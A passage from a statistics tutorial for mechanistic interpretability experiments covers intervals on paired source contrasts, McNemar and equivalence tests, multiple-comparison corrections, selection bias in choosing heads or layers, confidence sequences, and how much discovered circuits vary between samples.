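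The pass has another possible explanation. Changing the cue from X to X′ changes which option the expert recommends, but it also makes the expert disagree with the answer under discussion. The model may be responding to that disagreement rather than to the option. Eftekharizadeh kept the criterion unchanged and reported the pass together with both problems.

For the models that failed, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not show that they used the cue. The edits changed one direction at one token, in an early layer chosen because the cue was easiest to decode there. The expert's sentence also remained in the prompt, where later tokens could still attend to it. A model could rely heavily on the cue when it explains itself, yet hardly respond to such a small edit.

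## Reading the interval on a difference

A source contrast measured on one set of prompts would be somewhat different on another set. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the value that an unlimited supply of such prompts would produce. The usual 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that captures this value in about 95 studies out of 100. To tell mediation from disruption, the experimenter needs an interval on the difference in recovery rate between two sources, measured on the same prompts, because separate intervals on the two rates can lead to the wrong conclusion.

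In an invented experiment, a model answers 100 sums correctly when it sees each sum alone, but incorrectly when a friend's bad hint comes first. The experimenter patches the same site with activations from each of three sources in turn and counts the correct answers for each.

| Source | Sums recovered | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 50 | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| Random numbers | 47 | 37.5% to 56.7% |
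| Zeros | 36 | 27.3% to 45.8% |

A Wilson interval contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed one. A true rate $p$ belongs in it if the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of $p$, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself implies. If $k$ of $n$ problems recover, solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

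The simpler Wald interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, calculates its standard error from the observed rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) prefers Wilson intervals because Wald intervals perform poorly in small samples and at rates close to zero. If the unpatched model recovers none of the 100 sums, the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0, as if recovery were impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7 per cent.

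### The overlap error

Two sources can differ detectably even when their intervals overlap, as the clean and zero intervals do from 40.4 to 45.8 per cent. Requiring no overlap is too strict, even when the two rates come from different problems, because the clean rate is unlikely to be far too high at the same time as the zero rate is far too low. The standard errors of independent rates therefore combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives an interval on the difference of 0.4 to 27.6 points.

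The sources are also tested on the same sums, and some sums are easy to recover whatever the experimenter inserts. Comparing the sources sum by sum removes much of the variation due to difficulty.

| Control | Both recover | Clean only | Control only | Neither | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 28 | 22 | 8 | 42 | 14 points | 3.6 to 24.4 |
| Random numbers | 35 | 15 | 12 | 38 | 3 points | −7.2 to 13.2 |

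Only the sums on which the sources disagree affect the difference. If $b$ sums recover with the clean source only and $c$ with the control only, then

$$\hat D = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

and the interval is $\hat D \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$. For zeros, the standard error is 5.3 points.

The two recovery rates don't determine this interval, because it also depends on how many sums both sources recover. If zeros recovered only sums that the clean patch also recovered, there would be 14 clean-only successes and no zero-only ones, and the interval would be 7.2 to 20.8. If the two sources never recovered the same sum, the rates could still be 50 and 36 per cent, but the interval would be −4.0 to 32.0. A paper should therefore publish the four counts as well as the rates, so that readers can calculate the interval.

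*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends paired comparisons for network interventions in general, because a paired difference often varies much less than two separate estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the same advice for comparing two models on the same questions.

### The paired bootstrap and McNemar's test

The formula above works for answers scored right or wrong, but a paired bootstrap also works for logit differences and more complicated scores. The experimenter draws 100 problems at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each problem's clean and control results stay together. The experimenter calculates the difference for this new set, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95 per cent of the differences. For the invented data this gives about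 4 to 24 points for zeros and −7 to 13 for random numbers, which agrees with the formula.

Drawing the clean and control results separately would break the pairs and bring back the variation that pairing removes.

McNemar's test uses the same disagreements to test whether the two sources have equal recovery rates. If they do, a sum on which they disagree is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin. The usual statistic is

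$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

which is $14^2/30 = 6.5$ for zeros and $3^2/27 = 0.33$ for random numbers. The p-values, which are the probabilities of a split at least this uneven if the sources were equally good, are 0.011 and 0.56.

Calculating the coin-tossing probabilities exactly gives 0.016 and 0.70. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this exact version too cautious. They recommend either the formula above or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p values here are 0.011 and 0.57. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the mid-p version when there are fewer than 20 disagreements.

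McNemar's test can't replace an interval, because its p-value doesn't depend on the number of problems on which the sources agree. If the sources disagree on 30 problems, split 22 to 8, the p-value is the same whether the set has 100 problems or 10,000, but the difference is 14 percentage points with 100 problems and 0.14 percentage points with 10,000.

Both the formula and the bootstrap fail when there are hardly any disagreements. If two sources give the same result on all 20 problems of a small study, both intervals run from 0 to 0, even though the Wilson interval for the rate of disagreement extends to 16 per cent. Eftekharizadeh had this problem when comparing explanation text before and after an intervention. For Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measured effects were exactly zero, because the model always output the most probable word and the interventions rarely changed which word that was.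 Eftekharizadeh treats a zero-width interval in this case as a limit on what the measure can detect, and tests for equivalence on the underlying probabilities instead.

### Four verdicts

The random contrast of 3 points has a p-value of 0.56, but this doesn't show that random numbers work as well as the clean activation. A study with only ten sums would nearly always produce a large p-value too. Showing that a difference is negligible requires an equivalence margin, the largest difference that the experimenter has decided in advance to ignore.

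An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 15 points, the experimenter tests whether the data rule out a clean advantage of 15 points or more, and whether they rule out a random advantage that large. If both tests succeed at the 5 per cent level, the sources are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90 per cent interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each test leaves 5 per cent at one end.

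For random numbers, the 90 per cent interval is −5.5 to 11.5. The contrast is therefore equivalent to zero within 15 points, but not within 5 or even 10. The same data can support different verdicts under different margins:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved difference | The 95% interval excludes zero | Clean minus zeros: 3.6 to 24.4 |
| Negligible difference | The 90% interval lies inside the margin | Clean minus random, with a margin of 15 |
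| Unresolved | The 95% interval includes zero and the 90% interval extends beyond the margin | Clean minus random, with a margin of 5 |
| Resolved but too small to matter | The 95% interval excludes zero and the 90% interval lies inside the margin | A 2-point contrast on 10,000 sums (1.0 to 3.0), with a margin of 5 |

A resolved difference may still be too small to matter. The interval for the zero contrast excludes zero, but its lower end of 3.6 is below a margin of 5, the largest difference the experimenter was prepared to ignore. The data therefore don't establish that the true difference exceeds that margin.

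In large samples, effects are often distinguishable from zero but tiny. On 50,000 images, Kousar and Zia found an average content effect of 0.037 percentage points in MambaVision-B, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.011 to 0.062. That interval excludes zero, but the 90 per cent interval lies well inside their margin of 0.10.

### Choosing a margin

The strength of an equivalence result depends on its margin, and 15 points is a wide margin here because the clean patch recovers 50 per cent of the sums. The interval includes a clean advantage of up to 11.5 points, so nearly a quarter of the recovery could depend on the clean content even though the sources count as equivalent.

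Kousar and Zia based their margin of 0.10 points on two measurements, and fixed it after a pilot study but before the main runs. In MambaVision-T, the damage to a block typically varied between shuffles of the same perturbation, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 points and a range of about 0.17. A content effect below 0.10 would therefore be smaller than the usual gap between equally valid versions of the control. The margin was also 30 per cent of the average damage from removing a block. They wanted to compare it with the variation between training runs, but only one trained copy of each model was available.

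This approach suits source contrasts too. An experimenter could measure how much recovery varies between random vectors in a pilot, then decide what share of the clean patch's recovery would be too small to change the conclusion. A margin fixed in percentage points is a poor choice when the total effect is small, because a patch that recovers only 4 per cent of answers can't beat its control by more than 4 points. Kousar and Zia therefore added a margin relative to the damage. They set it only after the main analysis, in response to reviewers, and say readers should treat that result as descriptive.

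### How many problems a contrast needs

The width of the interval depends mainly on how often the sources disagree. If they disagree on a share $q$ of problems and the true difference is small, a 95 per cent interval with half-width $w$ requires about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, q}{w^2}$$

problems. The clean and random sources disagree on 27 per cent of the sums, so a half-width of 5 points needs $3.84 \times 0.27 / 0.05^2$, or about 415. Halving the width would take four times as many. If the sources disagreed on only 10 per cent of sums, about 154 would be enough. The 27 per cent is itself an estimate from 100 sums, and its Wilson interval of 19 to 36 per cent implies a requirement of anywhere from 300 to 560.

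A half-width equal to the margin is rarely enough to establish equivalence, because the observed difference would have to be almost exactly zero. With a margin of 5 points, an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence requires about 925 sums if the true difference is zero, and about 4,200 if the clean source is really 3 points better. An experimenter who can run only 100 sums should expect an unresolved result unless the margin is wide or the sources rarely disagree.

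*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses simulation to estimate the required sample size when the same items tend to be difficult for both models. The same method would work for comparing two sources in one model.

All these figures rely on an approximation that is good for samples of this size. Asiaee also gives intervals that hold exactly for any sample size, provided the scores are bounded. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the worst possible variation, and would need about 2,950 sums for a half-width of 5 points. Intervals that adapt to the actual variation can be much narrower. In one of Asiaee's paired comparisons, between two ways of simplifying an image classifier, the estimated difference was 0.033 in size. The Hoeffding interval extended 0.067 on each side and included zero, but an adaptive interval extended only 0.016 and excluded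 it.

The fixed-sample formulas also assume that the experimenter chose the site and the number of problems without looking at these results. Searching many sites, or stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero, requires a correction.

### What follows from an interval above zero

The interval for the zero contrast, 3.6 to 24.4, is good evidence that the value inserted at this site affects, on average, whether the model recovers. The site is therefore causally involved in some way, but this doesn't show that it carries the sum.

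Neither zeros nor random numbers contain information about the sum, but patching in random numbers scores 11 points higher than patching in zeros. The clean activation scores another 3 points higher. Only those 3 points could be due to anything the clean activation has and random numbers lack, and that difference is unresolved.

A smaller p-value would not distinguish mediation from disruption. When Kousar and Zia removed block L2B4 of MambaVision-T, McNemar's test against the intact model gave a p-value below $10^{-38}$, but shuffled perturbations of the same size did at least as much damage.

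Even a clear advantage over random numbers could come from the damage the random numbers do, or from some general property of clean runs. Asiaee separates estimation from identification on similar grounds. An interval indicates how precisely the experiment measured a quantity, but whether that quantity represents the claimed mechanism depends on the choice of controls.

An average contrast can also hide effects in opposite directions. The clean source beats zeros by 14 points, but eight sums are recovered only by zeros. The experimenter might look at these eight separately, since a clean activation may itself do damage in a run it doesn't match.

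An interval that includes zero also doesn't show that the site is uninvolved. Overwriting the corrupted activation with random numbers still recovers 47 sums, and the only open question is whether the clean content adds to that recovery.

### When one result is significant and another is not

An experimenter might compare each source with zeros instead of comparing the sources with each other. The clean source beats zeros by 14 points (3.6 to 24.4). Suppose 24 sums recover only with random numbers and 13 only with zeros. The random source then beats zeros by 11 points (−0.7 to 22.7). Only the first result is significant, but this doesn't show that the clean source works better than random numbers, because the two results differ by only 3 points and the interval on that difference is still −7.2 to 13.2.

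Gelman and Stern make this point in the title of a paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. The problem also arises when p-values are far from the threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which they would find convincing. These correspond to effects of 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt 2$ times that of each effect, so the results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

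The same mistake is easy to make with a list of significant components. In MambaVision-T, only block L3B3 had a significant content effect after correction for testing 12 blocks, at 0.190 points (0.097 to 0.285). The block before it, L3B2, had an effect of 0.124 (0.007 to 0.234), which was not significant after correction. Treating their errors as independent gives an interval on the difference of roughly −0.08 to 0.21, so the results don't show that L3B3 has a larger content effect than L3B2.

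### Prompts that are not independent

The intervals so far treat each sum as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the experimenter wrote 25 sums and used four wordings of each. If a patch works on one wording, it will probably work on the others, so the 100 prompts contain less information than 100 different sums.

When prompts come in groups of $m$ with correlation $\rho$ within each group, the variance of their average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent prompts. If each sum has four wordings and their paired differences have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 100 prompts give only as much precision as 40 independent ones. The interval for the zero contrast then widens to [−2.4, 30.4], which includes 0, so the difference is no longer resolved.

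A bootstrap can handle this by resampling whole sums, each with all its wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples its questions this way. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the standard error for the zero contrast were even 40 per cent too small, the corrected interval would include zero.

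The difference can be very large when an experiment combines a few conditions in many ways. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept to a model's activations at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model to report the position. To find which attention heads determine the answer, they patched one group of heads with activations from a run with the vector at position $i$ and another group with activations from a run with the vector at position $j$.

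Qwen3-4B reported position $j$ in 38.0 per cent of 1.62 million trials. The Wilson interval was 37.9 to 38.1, but those trials came from only ten positions, 100 concepts and 30 prompts in each of six formats. When Zou and colleagues resampled the source positions instead, the interval became 32.3 to 42.6, about fifty times as wide. This wider interval still supports their main conclusion, because the model reported position $i$ only 2.9 per cent of the time (2.2 to 3.7), but it would not support a claim that depended on a difference of one or two points. It also omits variation between prompts and concepts, and ten positions are few for a bootstrap.

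Their baseline, the unpatched clean run, doesn't depend on the concept or the position, so they computed its interval from 180 prompts, although most of the conditions they compared it with had 180,000 trials.

Running the same prompt again gives no new information if the model always gives the same output. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how Pythia-410M responds to the numbers of two symbols in a prompt. Three of their four symbol orderings allow only one prompt for each pair of counts. They compared two methods of choosing attention heads and reported an interval only for the random ordering, where the prompts differed. The advantage there was 0.039, with an interval of 0.015 to 0.065. Two of the other orderings gave advantages of 0.030 and 0.031, but repeating their prompts could not show whether those advantages would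 hold on other prompts.

### Several random seeds

A random vector may happen to work well or badly at a site. If the experimenter draws a new vector for every sum, this effect varies from sum to sum, and the ordinary interval already includes that variation. If the experimenter uses one vector for all 100 sums, they all share its effect, and adding more sums will not average it out.

The remedy is to use several vectors. For each sum, the experimenter averages the random source's results over the vectors and subtracts this average from the clean result. The bootstrap should then resample both the sums and the vectors. Tai does this by redrawing the seed, which determines the random values, in each bootstrap sample. Three vectors tested on 100 sums aren't 300 independent comparisons, because the vectors share the same sums and clean results.

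Resampling only three vectors understates the variance between them by about a third on average, so a paper should also give the result for each vector. Eftekharizadeh reports the mean and range of the controls over three seeds, and doesn't allow a claim to pass by combining favourable results from different seeds.

In Kousar and Zia's study, three blocks of MambaVision-B seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points when the control used a single shuffle. With ten shuffles, the effects fell to between 0.00 and 0.09, and none was significant. Variation between shuffles often adds little uncertainty once there are enough draws. Including it for ten shuffles widened the intervals for single blocks of MambaVision-T by at most 11 per cent.

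For the first block of Swin-T, the damage varied much more between shuffles, with a standard deviation of 1.32 points. An average over ten shuffles therefore has a standard error of about 0.42 points from the choice of shuffles alone. That is larger than the estimated content effect of 0.32 points, and testing more images would not reduce it.

### Recovery ratios with small denominators

A recovery score is the effect of a patch divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Prompts where that gap is close to zero can dominate the average.

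| Prompt | Gain from the patch | Clean minus corrupted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The average recovery across prompts is 2.03, even though the patch restored about half the gap on the two prompts where the gap was large. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives a better summary, 7.7/13.1, or 0.59. A bootstrap should resample the prompts and recalculate both totals each time, because the total gap is also an estimate. For a source contrast, it is safest to report the difference in logits or percentage points first and the ratio second.

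Asiaee clips each recovery score to between 0 and 1. This prevents extreme values, but it can also make the average effect positive when it would otherwise be 0. If a patch has a recovery of −0.4 on half the prompts and 0.4 on the rest, the average is 0 before clipping and 0.2 after. Clipping would also hide the negative scores of heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

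A small overall effect also makes the normalised score more sensitive to measurement error. In Li and colleagues' study, changing the symbol counts moved the logit difference by 3.184 in one ordering and only 0.239 in another. An error of 0.05 in measuring a patch's effect would shift the normalised score by less than 0.02 in the first case and by 0.21 in the second.

The share of clean recovery that a control reproduces is also a ratio. In the invented experiment, the random source recovers 47 sums and the clean source 50, so the share is 94 per cent, with an approximate interval of 76 to 116 per cent. If the random source had recovered only 4 sums and the clean source 5, and the two had disagreed on 5 sums, the share would be 80 per cent, with an interval of roughly 30 to 213 per cent. That interval is too wide to show whether the control reproduces most of the effect.

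Eftekharizadeh checks whether the effect itself differs from zero before interpreting the share of it that a control reproduces. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030). Dividing by an effect this close to zero makes the share unstable, and treating a large share as further evidence against the cue would count the missing effect twice.

Combining components into one ratio, as Kousar and Zia's content share $R$ does, stops a single block with almost no damage from dominating the result, but noise can still make the ratio positive. For MambaVision-B, $R$ is 0.25, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.46. Without the correction for sampling noise, noise alone would have produced a value of about 0.32.

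## Choosing sites and stopping without bias

The intervals described so far assume that the experimenter chose the site before seeing any results. Most experimenters instead patch every head or layer and then study the one with the largest effect. Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matters for a task, and each is tested separately at the 5 per cent level. About seven heads (144 × 0.05 = 7.2) will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or 99.9 per cent.

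The best of these heads will also look convincing, because the largest of 144 independent normal errors is on average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. If each head's recovery rate has a standard error of 4 points, the useless head with the largest error will seem to restore 10 or 11 points. Sweeps over layers can be even more misleading. Neighbouring layers hold similar content, so they tend to have similar errors on the same prompts, and a chance peak can rise and fall smoothly across several layers, much as the effect of a real stage of processing would.

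### Why the interval on the winner is too favourable

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Effects chosen for being large tend to overestimate the true effect, as *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with many treatments, explains. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the problem. If all the candidates have independent errors of the same size, and both true effects and errors are normally distributed, the average overstatement is

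$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Suppose the true effects of 144 heads have a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors one of 4. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 5, and $h^2$ is 9/25. The best head will measure about 13 points above the average, but its true advantage will average less than 5.

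In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, and small when one candidate was clearly best. A head that dominates its task may therefore need little correction, but borderline heads need more.

The confidence interval for the head with the largest estimated effect has the same bias. If none of the 144 heads has an effect, that head's 95 per cent interval will lie entirely above zero in about 97 per cent of studies. A bootstrap that resamples the prompts but keeps the chosen head doesn't correct this, because it doesn't repeat the selection. Asiaee recommends either correcting such intervals or labelling them as optimistic.

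### Separate prompts for choosing and testing

The simplest remedy is to choose the site on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. The errors that helped a head rank highest on the first set don't carry over to the second, so the usual confidence interval is valid again.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) chose and tested attention heads on separate prompts, using a copying task in GPT-2 small. Each prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang split 200 prompts in half, zeroed each of the 144 heads on one half, and chose the five with the largest effects. On the other half, zeroing one of these five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (0.353 to 0.474). The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets drawn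 from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads.

This comparison also needs new prompts, because the top five heads beat every other set of five by construction on the prompts used to select them, even if no head matters.

Testing on held-out prompts removes the selection bias from the search for heads, but it doesn't distinguish mediation from disruption. When Juli Huang compared the effect of zeroing the heads on copying with the effect on arithmetic, the difference was 0.139, and 7.8 per cent of random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 and the share of random sets rose to 27.4 per cent. Zeroing these heads may therefore damage the model's performance generally.

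A fault in the code would also repeat on new prompts. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads together. Its results correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct method, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

Every further choice needs its own data. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, patched 1,152 heads one at a time on discovery pairs. It then used validation pairs to decide how many of the best heads to patch together, and tested the final set once on held-out pairs. To save computation, *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by their attention patterns and ablated only the top 32. It chose eight of these by the lower ends of their bootstrap intervals, which penalizes heads with noisy effects, and tested them on 256 new prompts.

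Separate batches don't help avoid bias if they contain the same prompts, as they did for most of the symbol orderings that Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues had stronger evidence from a different task. Ablating eight heads chosen only on strings of symbols lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers.

A single split can also give a favorable result by chance. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* repeated the split 200 times, choosing the site again each time. The repeats show whether a result depends on one division of the data, but they are not 200 independent replications because the splits share prompts.

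### Freezing the site before running the controls

Choosing a layer by its comparison with a control source can also bias the result. Suppose an experimenter patches clean and random activations at 28 layers and reports the layer where the clean source outperforms the random one by the most. This favours layers where chance raised the clean result and lowered the random one. If the errors in these differences are independent, with a standard error of 5 points, the largest difference will average about 10 points even when the two sources are equally good.

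It is safer to choose the layer by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the one with the highest clean recovery on the selection prompts. The experimenter then records the layer, token positions, sources, score and number of test prompts before running any controls. A drop in score on new data is normal, and it happened with Eftekharizadeh's top-ranked components.

The record should also define each measure precisely. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tried to reproduce a method for finding attention heads associated with social bias. It tested two interpretations of the method's comparison baseline, and the ten heads selected under each had only two in common. Neither interpretation reproduced the reported concentration of heads in late layers, although the measurements were highly reliable.

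### Correcting for many tests

When there is too little data to split, or when the claim concerns several sites, the experimenter can require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the error rate by the number of tests. For 144 heads, each p-value must be below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, and each confidence interval must extend 3.58 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Keeping the intervals at their original width takes about 3.3 times as many prompts.

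The threshold rises slowly as the number of sites grows. Even for the 2.7 billion sites that Kramár and colleagues counted in one large model, it is only about 6.7 standard errors, although normal approximations are unreliable that far into the tail. The count should include every combination tried, so a search over 28 layers, three sets of token positions and two scores counts as 168 tests.

Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive and never finds fewer effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/K$, the second with $0.05/(K-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. With five invented layers:

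| Layer | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | Both |
| 17 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | Holm only |
| 15 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | Holm only |
| 18 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | Neither |

Neither method requires the tests to be independent, but both are stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give nearly the same results. A permutation test allows for this. If the clean and random sources work equally well on every problem, swapping their labels should make no systematic difference. The experimenter tosses a coin for each problem, swaps the two sources' results at all layers if it lands heads, and records the largest contrast at any layer. After repeating this $B$ times, the experimenter counts the number of repetitions, $k$, in which the largest contrast is at least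 as big as the real one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

Each repetition of the test includes the whole search, so the p-value already accounts for the search. Swapping all the layers together preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. The test doesn't correct the estimated size of the peak, which still has to be estimated again on new prompts.

### When to report a band of layers

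An experimenter can sometimes tell from the data that a region matters, but not which layer in it matters most. To check, they can bootstrap the problems, find the peak again in each sample, and see how much it moves. If it falls at layer 16, 17 or 18 in 90 per cent of samples, the evidence for that three-layer band is stronger than the evidence for layer 17 alone. The test on new prompts should then use the average over the band, because picking the best layer in it would reintroduce selection bias.

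Li and colleagues prove when a ranking is reliable. Suppose a head's score varies between independent prompt pairs no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\nu$. With $n$ pairs and $H$ heads, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every average lies within

$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2H/0.05)}{n}}$$

of its true value. If the true scores of heads $m$ and $m+1$ in the ranking differ by more than $2\eta$, the sample will then identify the top $m$ correctly. For 144 heads and 1,000 pairs, the gap must exceed $0.26\nu$. Heads closer together than this may change places in another sample.

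A band of layers can also describe findings that vary between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selected different heads for different questions, but about 70 to 76 per cent of the selections made by its targeted methods were in the middle layers and 2 to 5 per cent were in the early layers.

### Repeated looking

An experimenter who checks results as they arrive and stops when they look good is searching over sample sizes. Testing at the 5 per cent level after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, gives about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false positive. If the testing continues indefinitely, the chance approaches 100 per cent.

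One solution is to fix the number of prompts and look at the results only once. For people who want to monitor an experiment, Asiaee recommends confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95 per cent chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The experimenter can therefore stop at any time, for any reason.

In Asiaee's method, researchers first declare which inputs and interventions the average covers. In one test, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped hidden values between pairs of images in both versions. One simplified network agreed with the original 98.4 per cent of the time when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 55.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. A claim that the simplified network is faithful therefore has to specify the swaps.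 In a patching study, researchers would declare the prompts, how they corrupt them, and the sites.

Monitoring has a price. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a fixed-size 95 per cent interval with half-width $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2n)}$. A half-width of 0.05 therefore requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738 \text{ runs}$$

The simple anytime version divides the 5 per cent chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ a share of $\delta_n = 6 \times 0.05/(\pi^2 n^2)$. The shares add up to 0.05, but at 738 runs the share is only 0.000000056, so the half-width becomes

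$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{17.39}{1476}} \approx 0.11$$

Reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 runs, nearly six times as many.

### How betting narrows the interval

Real scores often vary much less than Hoeffding's inequality assumes. Asiaee's other confidence sequence takes advantage of this by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value $m$ of the true average. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and after scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$ has

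$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\bigr)$$

where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every value of $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20.

The gambler's capital grows quickly when scores are consistent. Suppose every score is 1 and the gambler bets against an average of 0.95 with the maximum stake Asiaee allows, $\lambda = 0.5$. Each run multiplies the capital by 1.025, so it passes 20 after 122 runs. Asiaee's gambler starts with a stake of zero and needs 125 runs, while the anytime Hoeffding version needs 4,172.

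Asiaee also applied both versions to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, restoring the clean activations of all the heads in a circuit together:

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Runs to show at least 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to show at least 0.90, betting | Runs to show at least 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
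| 7 heads | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

At 2,000 runs, the intervals had half-widths of about 0.070 with Hoeffding and 0.005 with betting. They are narrow enough to be useful, but they apply to clipped recovery scores and the experiment had no random source, so they don't show that the heads' content was necessary for the recovery.

A confidence sequence doesn't correct for choosing among sites either. With a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, the gambler must reach 2,880 units instead of 20. If the capital grows by a steady percentage per run, reaching the higher threshold takes about 2.7 times as many runs.

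### How much circuits change between samples

Even with careful testing, the site found on one set of prompts may differ from the one found on another. Researchers have studied this mainly in circuits, using algorithms that score every connection between components and keep the highest-scoring ones. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. An index of 0.56 means two circuits of equal size share 72 per cent of their connections.

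Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each connection. They resampled the prompts 100 times with a bootstrap, generated new datasets, and paraphrased the prompts. The average overlaps were 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799, but they varied widely:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
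|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched connections exactly in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With gradient approximations, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that a circuit found using a single dataset is unreliable, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average bootstrap overlap is above 0.8.

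Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are less worried about resampling because a better scoring method reduces the variance it causes. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, even if most of the change happens where the gradient is zero. In one of their examples, a branch that contributes 2/3 to the output scores 10/9, so it ranks above a branch that contributes 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step, which gives the correct 2/3. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more.

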